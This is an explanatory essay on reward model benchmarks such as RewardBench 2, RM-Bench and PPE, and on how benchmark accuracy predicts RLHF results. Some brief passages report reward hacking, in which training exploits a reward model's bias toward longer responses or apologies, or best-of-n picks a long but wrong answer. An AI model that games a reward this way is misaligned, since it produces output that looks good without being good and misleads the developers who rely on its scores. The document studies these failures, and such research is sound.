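*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version. In the original results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, had the highest average, at 77.2%. The best reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 76.7%.

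Part of the drop comes from the format. In five of the six subject areas, the model has to pick one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Each such question contains three pairs, the correct response against each wrong one. A model that fails the question has lost at least one of those pairs and at most all three. If it answers a share P of the questions correctly, its pairwise accuracy on the same responses lies between

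P and 1 − (1 − P)/3.

A model that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly ranks between 70% and 90% of the pairs correctly. Moving from two options to four could therefore lower a score from 90% to 70% even if the pairs were no harder.

The format can't explain the results on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter u. A program checks whether each response obeys, so the labels should contain almost no noise. QRM-Gemma-2-27B picked the right response for only 37.2% of these prompts, so it ranked at most 79% of the pairs correctly. Yet it scored 95.8% on safety and 95.4% on recognising responses that stay on topic.

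The sixth area, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Unlike pairwise accuracy, this tests whether the score gap is small when the difference in quality is small. The leading models scored from about 61% to 88% on Ties.

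The number of options also complicates MRMBench, which Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probing Preference Representations*. The benchmark uses single responses instead of pairs. The researchers keep a reward model fixed and train a small classifier on its internal representation of each response. The classifier predicts how an existing dataset labelled the response for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. The easy version has two possible labels for each quality and the hard version has three.

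GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the better models, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. (The paper's text gives 64.5% for the hard version, but the six scores in its table average 67.0%.) This drop is weak evidence that reward models miss subtle differences, because the hard version has three labels instead of two, so guessing gives 33% instead of 50%. The labels are also very unevenly distributed. In the training data for complexity, the most common label covers 87% of responses in the easy version but only 43% in the hard one. Eleven models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity on the easy version, which suggests that their classifiers gave the more common label to almost every response.

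Complexity accounts for 5.3 points of GPM's 12.6-point fall. GPM's score for helpfulness, the quality closest to overall preference, rose from 71.1% to 71.8%.

### When "hard" means a misleading style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) labels its comparisons easy, normal and hard, but these terms do not mean clear, medium and close pairs.

They took most of the responses from one strong model, GPT-4o, so that the chosen response would not stand out just because a stronger model wrote it. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into a correct response, and people confirmed that the original was right and the altered version wrong. For maths and code, they sampled many responses to each prompt and used answer keys and test programs to pick one correct and one incorrect response. Each safety pair contains a refusal and an answer, and some of the harmful answers came from a different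 model.

GPT-4o then rewrote every response in plainer styles, so that each existed in three forms: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every form of the correct response with every form of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones.

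The difference in correctness is meant to be the same at all three difficulty levels, so the drop in accuracy from easy to hard measures how much style affects the reward model's scores. A model that scored responses only on style, always favouring the more elaborate one, would get 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard, while a model that ignored style would get the same accuracy on all three.

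The table gives results from the original paper, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 models and from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

| Model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
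| HelpSteer3, English data | 2025 | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual data | 2025 | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual data, written critiques | 2025 | 92.1% | 88.5% | 75.9% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training pairs | 2026 | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Skywork had the best overall score in 2024 but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones. This would make sense if SOLAR tends to prefer plainer responses, but would be very strange if the hard pairs were closer in quality.

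The ranking of the two ordinary HelpSteer3 models also reverses between easy and hard comparisons. The model trained on English data is 5.6 points better on easy comparisons, and the one trained on multilingual data is 8.9 points better on hard ones. They are almost equal on normal comparisons, so they seem to detect errors about equally well and to differ mainly in how much style affects their scores. Wang and colleagues traced most of this difference to length. When both responses were short, the English model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the researchers replaced the wrong response with its longer version. The same change lowered the multilingual model's accuracy only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

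Even the multilingual model's overall lead depends partly on how the domains are weighted. The overall score gives chat, code, maths and safety equal weight. But the two models' easy, normal and hard scores match an average over all prompts, 73% of which concern maths or safety. Weighting every prompt equally would give overall scores of 83.0% and 84.0% and shrink the lead from 2.5 points to 1.0.

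In the Gemma experiment, Wang, Donoway and Murfet deliberately changed the bias. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's losses on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, then retrained the model with more weight on pairs that should improve the hard results and worsen the easy ones. Averaged over five training runs, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and normal accuracy fell by 1.5. The overall score fell by only 0.4 points, which hid the large changes in easy and hard accuracy. Because they used RM-Bench to choose the weights, the gain on hard comparisons may be smaller elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, the score fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

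These may not be the best current scores. According to the same study, the reward models least affected by length and formatting on RM-Bench are a series trained on 26 million selected pairs.

### Accuracy when the answer can be checked

The normal comparisons come closest to testing fine discrimination with reliable labels, because the two responses match in style and one contains a confirmed error. Some labels may still be wrong, since GPT-4o could have dropped an error when it shortened a response. The best overall model of 2024 scored 74.7% on the normal comparisons. The later HelpSteer3 model that writes critiques scored 88.5% on the same comparisons, so at least 13.8 points of the older model's shortfall came from the model rather than the labels.

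*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a Berkeley benchmark that separates human opinion from correctness more explicitly. One of its two collections contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two unnamed models. The researchers left out ties when they calculated accuracy, which removes some of the closest pairs.

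For the other collection, they took 2,555 prompts from tests of general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following, and had a language model answer each prompt 32 times. Programs marked the answers right or wrong. The researchers generally dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers were right, partly to exclude lucky guesses. They then drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model. These errors arose naturally, unlike the ones inserted into RM-Bench's chat responses.

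Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model in the study, averaged 69% on the second collection, where the answers were checked. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary by Frick, Li and colleagues, gives its accuracy on the human votes in the first collection as 66.6% for the more demanding prompts. The human votes surely contain more noise, but if that noise were the main reason for low accuracy, reward models should have done far better on the checked pairs.

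| Model | Human votes, hard prompts | Checked answers, average | Checked answers, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 59% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 57% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 57% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 55% |
| Baseline that prefers longer responses | 59.8% | 46% | 48% |

The rankings differ between the two collections. OffsetBias ranked second among reward models on checked answers, but on human votes it did slightly worse than the baseline that prefers longer responses. That baseline did worse than guessing on checked answers and was right only 31% of the time on code. Predicting people's votes and recognising correct answers are partly different skills, so a reward model trained for one may be mediocre at the other.

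However, reward models can score low on checked answers for a reason that often doesn't apply to pairs people rated as close. To judge two answers to a graduate-level science question, a reward model may have to know the correct answer, and it has to score them without first working through the problem. Models that write a critique before scoring can work through it, and they did better on RM-Bench's maths problems. Of NVIDIA's two models trained on the English data, the one that writes critiques scored 92.7% on those problems, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary reward model. The two started from different language models, so the critiques may not explain the whole gain. Models that write critiques also use more than 100 times as much computing per response, which makes them impractical for much reinforcement learning.

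### Pairs that are hard for a model but clear to people

An example from Liu and colleagues shows why a benchmark's hard pairs can't substitute for pairs that people rate as close. Two one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, differ by one word. One correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the other says entanglement. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct explanation 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It scored a longer version of the wrong explanation 4.66.

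The model gave the two short explanations nearly equal scores, but a physicist would probably not consider them close. RM-Bench did not collect ratings of preference strength, and such ratings depend on what the annotator knows. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, an annotator who spotted the mistake should have chosen a stronger rating than "slightly better", while one who missed it might have seen no difference.

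When people rate two responses as close, the choice between them can be a matter of taste, as with the two photosynthesis answers in NVIDIA's guidelines. No answer key or test program could settle such a choice, so benchmarks that require a provably better response have to leave these pairs out. These benchmarks can show that a reward model misses errors or is swayed by formatting, but not how well it predicts slight preferences.

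Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by asking several annotators to rate how strongly they prefer one response over the other in pairs with confirmed errors. The confirmed errors would supply reliable labels, and the ratings would show which pairs people find close. If a reward model were still less accurate on pairs with weaker rated preferences, annotators' wrong choices could not explain the drop. This test would cover only close pairs that differ in correctness, but it would show how often people and reward models miss the same mistakes.

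## Which errors matter when the reward model is used

Low accuracy on close pairs matters in practice only if it makes the resulting language model worse. Meta's Llama 2 team thought that accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the chat model. The team did not report testing this, for example by training two chat models with reward models that differ only in their accuracy on close pairs. Nobody else seems to have published such a test, so the evidence is indirect.

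### Weighting errors by their cost

The argument for Meta's view is that choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal responses loses very little. To take this into account, one can weight each error by the quality it loses:

average loss = w₁(1 − a₁)d₁ + … + wₖ(1 − aₖ)dₖ,

where w is the share of pairs at a given strength, a is the accuracy there, and d is the average difference in true reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, differences of 3 and 0.2 describe pairs on which 95% and 55% of people choose the better response. In the following invented case, two reward models judge 100 such pairs.

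| | Pairs | Difference in reward | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 50 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Close pairs | 50 | 0.2 | 22 | 12 |
| **Total errors** | | | **24** | **24** |
| **Total reward lost** | | | **10.4** | **38.4** |

Both models have a headline accuracy of 76%, but B's errors cost nearly four times as much as A's.

This weighting could change which of Meta's training margins look better. Large margins raised accuracy by 0.3 points on the clearest pairs compared with small margins, but lowered it by 0.7 points on the closest pairs and slightly reduced average accuracy. With the reward differences above, the gain outweighs the loss unless the closest pairs outnumber the clearest by more than six to one.

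Random errors on close pairs also do limited damage to best-of-n selection, in which a developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. In that case, accuracy on random pairs fully determines how well selection works. A reward model with accuracy a achieves a fraction

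sin(π(a − ½))

of the improvement that a perfect one would achieve, whatever the value of n. At 75% accuracy, the fraction is 71%. Yet this reward model picks the better response only 53% of the time when the true rewards differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with 92% when they differ by two. It is close to guessing on the closest pairs and still useful.

The weak point in Meta's argument is that an annotator's rating may not reflect how serious an error is. If two medical answers differ only in the dose, an annotator who overlooks the dose will rate them as close, but choosing the wrong one could be dangerous.

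### When close comparisons decide the outcome

A strong language model often gives similar responses to the same prompt, which is probably why close pairs became more common in Llama 2's data. Selection and training then depend mostly on how the reward model ranks close pairs.

An error matters more when it changes which response ranks first, but neither accuracy nor error weighted by quality gap reflects this. Suppose four responses have true quality 8, 7, 6 and 5. One reward model ranks them 8, 5, 7, 6, and another ranks them 6, 8, 7, 5. Each gets two of the six pairs wrong, and the quality gaps in those pairs total three points, so the models are equal on both measures. But the first selects the best response, and the second selects one that is two points worse.

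Small errors can also add up if they all favour the same thing. Suppose two reward models are each 55% accurate on close pairs, and the better response is the longer one in half of those pairs. The first model is right 55% of the time whichever response is longer. The second is right 85% of the time when the better response is longer and 25% of the time when it is shorter, so it favours the longer response in 80% of pairs. Training with the second model steadily lengthens responses, while training with the first doesn't push length either way.

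*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of several sizes in reinforcement learning. It reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, subtracts a length penalty from the reward when a response is too long and its score is positive.

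Training can exaggerate features other than length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model trained with it apologised more and more until training collapsed. A preference for apologies might decide only a few close pairs in a test set, but reinforcement learning can make apologies far more common than they are in that set.

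### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Some errors matter more than others because training favours the highest-scoring responses. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal result then multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that errors among the best responses matter far more than errors among the worst. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, the top tenth of responses gets 40% of the probability and the bottom tenth gets 0.4%.

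The harm these errors do depends on how hard the developer optimises. The next table shows the average percentile rank, among all the language model's responses to a prompt, of the response that best-of-n selection would pick. The best response has a percentile of 100.

| Flaw in the reward model | Accuracy on random pairs | Best of 4 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.0 | 98.0 |
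| Reverses the order within the best 10% | 99% | 79.8 | 91.9 |
| Ranks the worst 1% above all the others | 98% | 77.1 | 59.5 |

Reversing the order of the best 10% of responses hardly matters when the reward model selects from four responses, but it lowers the selected response by six percentile points when there are 50. Even then, the selected response is better than most. Overrating some terrible responses does much more harm, because a set of 50 has a 39% chance of containing at least one of them. This supports Meta's emphasis on clear pairs, since every such error ranks a terrible response above a better one. However, a test set of ordinary pairs would contain few of these errors, so a reward model with this flaw would look excellent, with 98% accuracy.

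*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports an example from best-of-n selection on maths problems. A long response with many reasoning steps scored higher than 99.8% of all the responses, although its answer was wrong and it ignored the required format. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that one of them will look well reasoned but be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their theory with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model checked which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They improved the rubrics by comparing sample responses, either "good" ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or "great" ones from stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of responses from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, and from a weaker one, Qwen3-8B-Base. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base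 with each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its responses with those of Qwen3-8B.

| Sample responses used to improve the rubrics | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
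| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair gave lower accuracy on the weaker responses but higher accuracy on the stronger ones, and the language model trained with it won more often. The last two rows fit this pattern less well, since the diverse pairs had lower accuracy on strong responses but higher win rates. The researchers counted ties as errors, so accuracies below 50% do not mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates may not reflect human preferences.

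Wen and colleagues studied the same question with ordinary reward models. They trained ten on the same data after reversing different shares of the labels, then treated each in turn as the true standard while using the other nine to guide a language model. They then built test sets from responses at different ranks and checked how well accuracy on each set predicted the results. For best-of-n, accuracy on pairs of middling and poor responses was the best predictor. For proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs of top and middling responses. The researchers suggest that PPO changes the language model more, so the reward model has to judge responses of higher quality.

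Neither experiment separates clear pairs from close ones. Two excellent answers can differ clearly, for example if only one tells a patient to get an urgent scan, and two terrible answers can be equally bad. Still, both experiments suggest that the responses in a test set should be similar in quality to those the reward model will score.

### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Several groups have compared reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of the language models they help produce. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "proxy gap".

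Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons for RewardBench 2. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills, and 113 reward models each picked one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their picks. The correlation was weaker for scores on the Ties section, which measures whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. This skill may still be useful, because none of the seven tests measured it directly.

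The benchmark predicted the results of PPO less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. The starting model averaged 54.1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raised this to 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about as well as DPO, as long as they came from the same line of models as the language model. Those from a different line, such as Llama Instruct, often failed to improve the language model even when they had top benchmark scores. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

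Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models by using each one to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring response became the chosen one in a training pair, and a response of random rank became the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. The best reward model raised Llama's Arena score from 1178 to 1216, but four of the nine lowered it slightly, to between 1172 and 1176.

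Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these scores, and the benchmark's correlation with them reached 0.77. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many measures also makes the correlation look stronger than it is. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the OffsetBias and Nemotron reward models are both about 59% accurate on the harder prompts, yet the models trained with them scored 1200 and 1172.

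Scores in a reward model's worst categories predicted the results better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one category. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but the researchers had deliberately picked models with high RewardBench scores, so those scores varied little. The 113 reward models in the RewardBench 2 study covered a wide range, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so correlations from the two studies are not directly comparable.

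*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs, comes closest to testing whether clear pairs should count for more. Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose the best of five responses and found that the benchmark's rankings correlated positively with the quality of the choices. They then asked two large language models to judge each pair ten times and gave more weight to pairs on which the 20 judgements agreed. This did not improve the correlation, as it probably should have if clear pairs mattered most. But the weights came from language models rather than people, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the method made the test too easy. They did not test reinforcement learning.

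Testing several responses at once may help more. In *RMB*, test items that required a reward model to rank one good response above several worse ones generally predicted selection better than pairs did. Wen and colleagues found a smaller effect when they used five responses per prompt instead of two. The rank correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Taking the test responses from the language model they were optimising gave no consistent improvement, though it should have helped if close comparisons between similar responses were decisive.

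The main results suggest that accuracy is a useful but incomplete guide. On the original RewardBench pairs, the rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. As optimisation continued, quality barely fell with some combinations of reward model and true judge but fell noticeably with others. Independent noise alone would not produce that difference, so some errors must have been systematic.

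Newer benchmarks report similar limits. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, found a rank correlation of 0.70 between its scores and best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. Its published p-values imply that it tested only nine reward models, too few to show that one benchmark is better. It also measured quality by similarity to counsellors' own replies, so a good but unusual reply would score poorly. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. Accuracy alone predicted training results only weakly, but a score that also checked the reasons correlated with them at 0.92 to 0.96. For example, a reward model that prefers the right response because it is longer is still counted as accurate, and the mistake shows up only later, in training.

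### Score gaps and the speed of training

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, which affects how fast reinforcement learning works. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this with reward variance, which equals half the average squared score gap between two responses from the language model. If the variance is low, the responses get nearly the same reward, and training has little signal to learn from. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

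To test this, researchers trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with a strong reward model standing in for human judgement. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate the strong one and made a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but with smaller gaps between scores. After all the rewards were scaled in the same way, the sixth model's rewards had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. It improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

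Across these six reward models, the true improvement after one pass over the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including a reward model that ranked responses perfectly but was designed to have small gaps between their rewards. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped improving the language model sooner, and some eventually made it worse.

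The result doesn't apply to best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In reinforcement learning, two reward models with the same accuracy on close pairs can therefore differ in usefulness. The result also makes Meta's margins harder to judge, because the margins changed the score gaps much more than they changed accuracy.

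Reward variance also depends on the language model, since one model may rarely write responses that another writes often. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance had poor accuracy, and its high rewards did not lead to better responses.

### What developers do with close pairs

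Meta later discarded pairs with similar responses when training the Llama 3 reward model, and dropped the margin term from the loss. This fits Meta's view that clear pairs matter most, but noisy labels on close pairs would also be a sufficient reason to remove them.

OpenAI reached a different conclusion in 2020, when leaving out low-confidence labels made its summarisation reward model worse. The amount of data may explain the difference. OpenAI's summary dataset has about 177,000 comparisons, while Meta already had more than 1.4 million for Llama 2 and could more easily do without some. OpenAI's ratings also measured confidence, so some pairs with low ratings may have had a real difference in quality that was hard to judge.

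Even when close comparisons are filtered out of its training data, a reward model still has to compare responses of similar quality when it is used. *Rufus-Air* tried reinforcement learning on HelpSteer3 prompts, which covered more varied tasks than Anthropic's older helpfulness and harmlessness data, but its reward model had difficulty scoring the responses reliably. Rewards rose slowly, and the language model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. *Rufus-Air* therefore used the Anthropic prompts for its final model.
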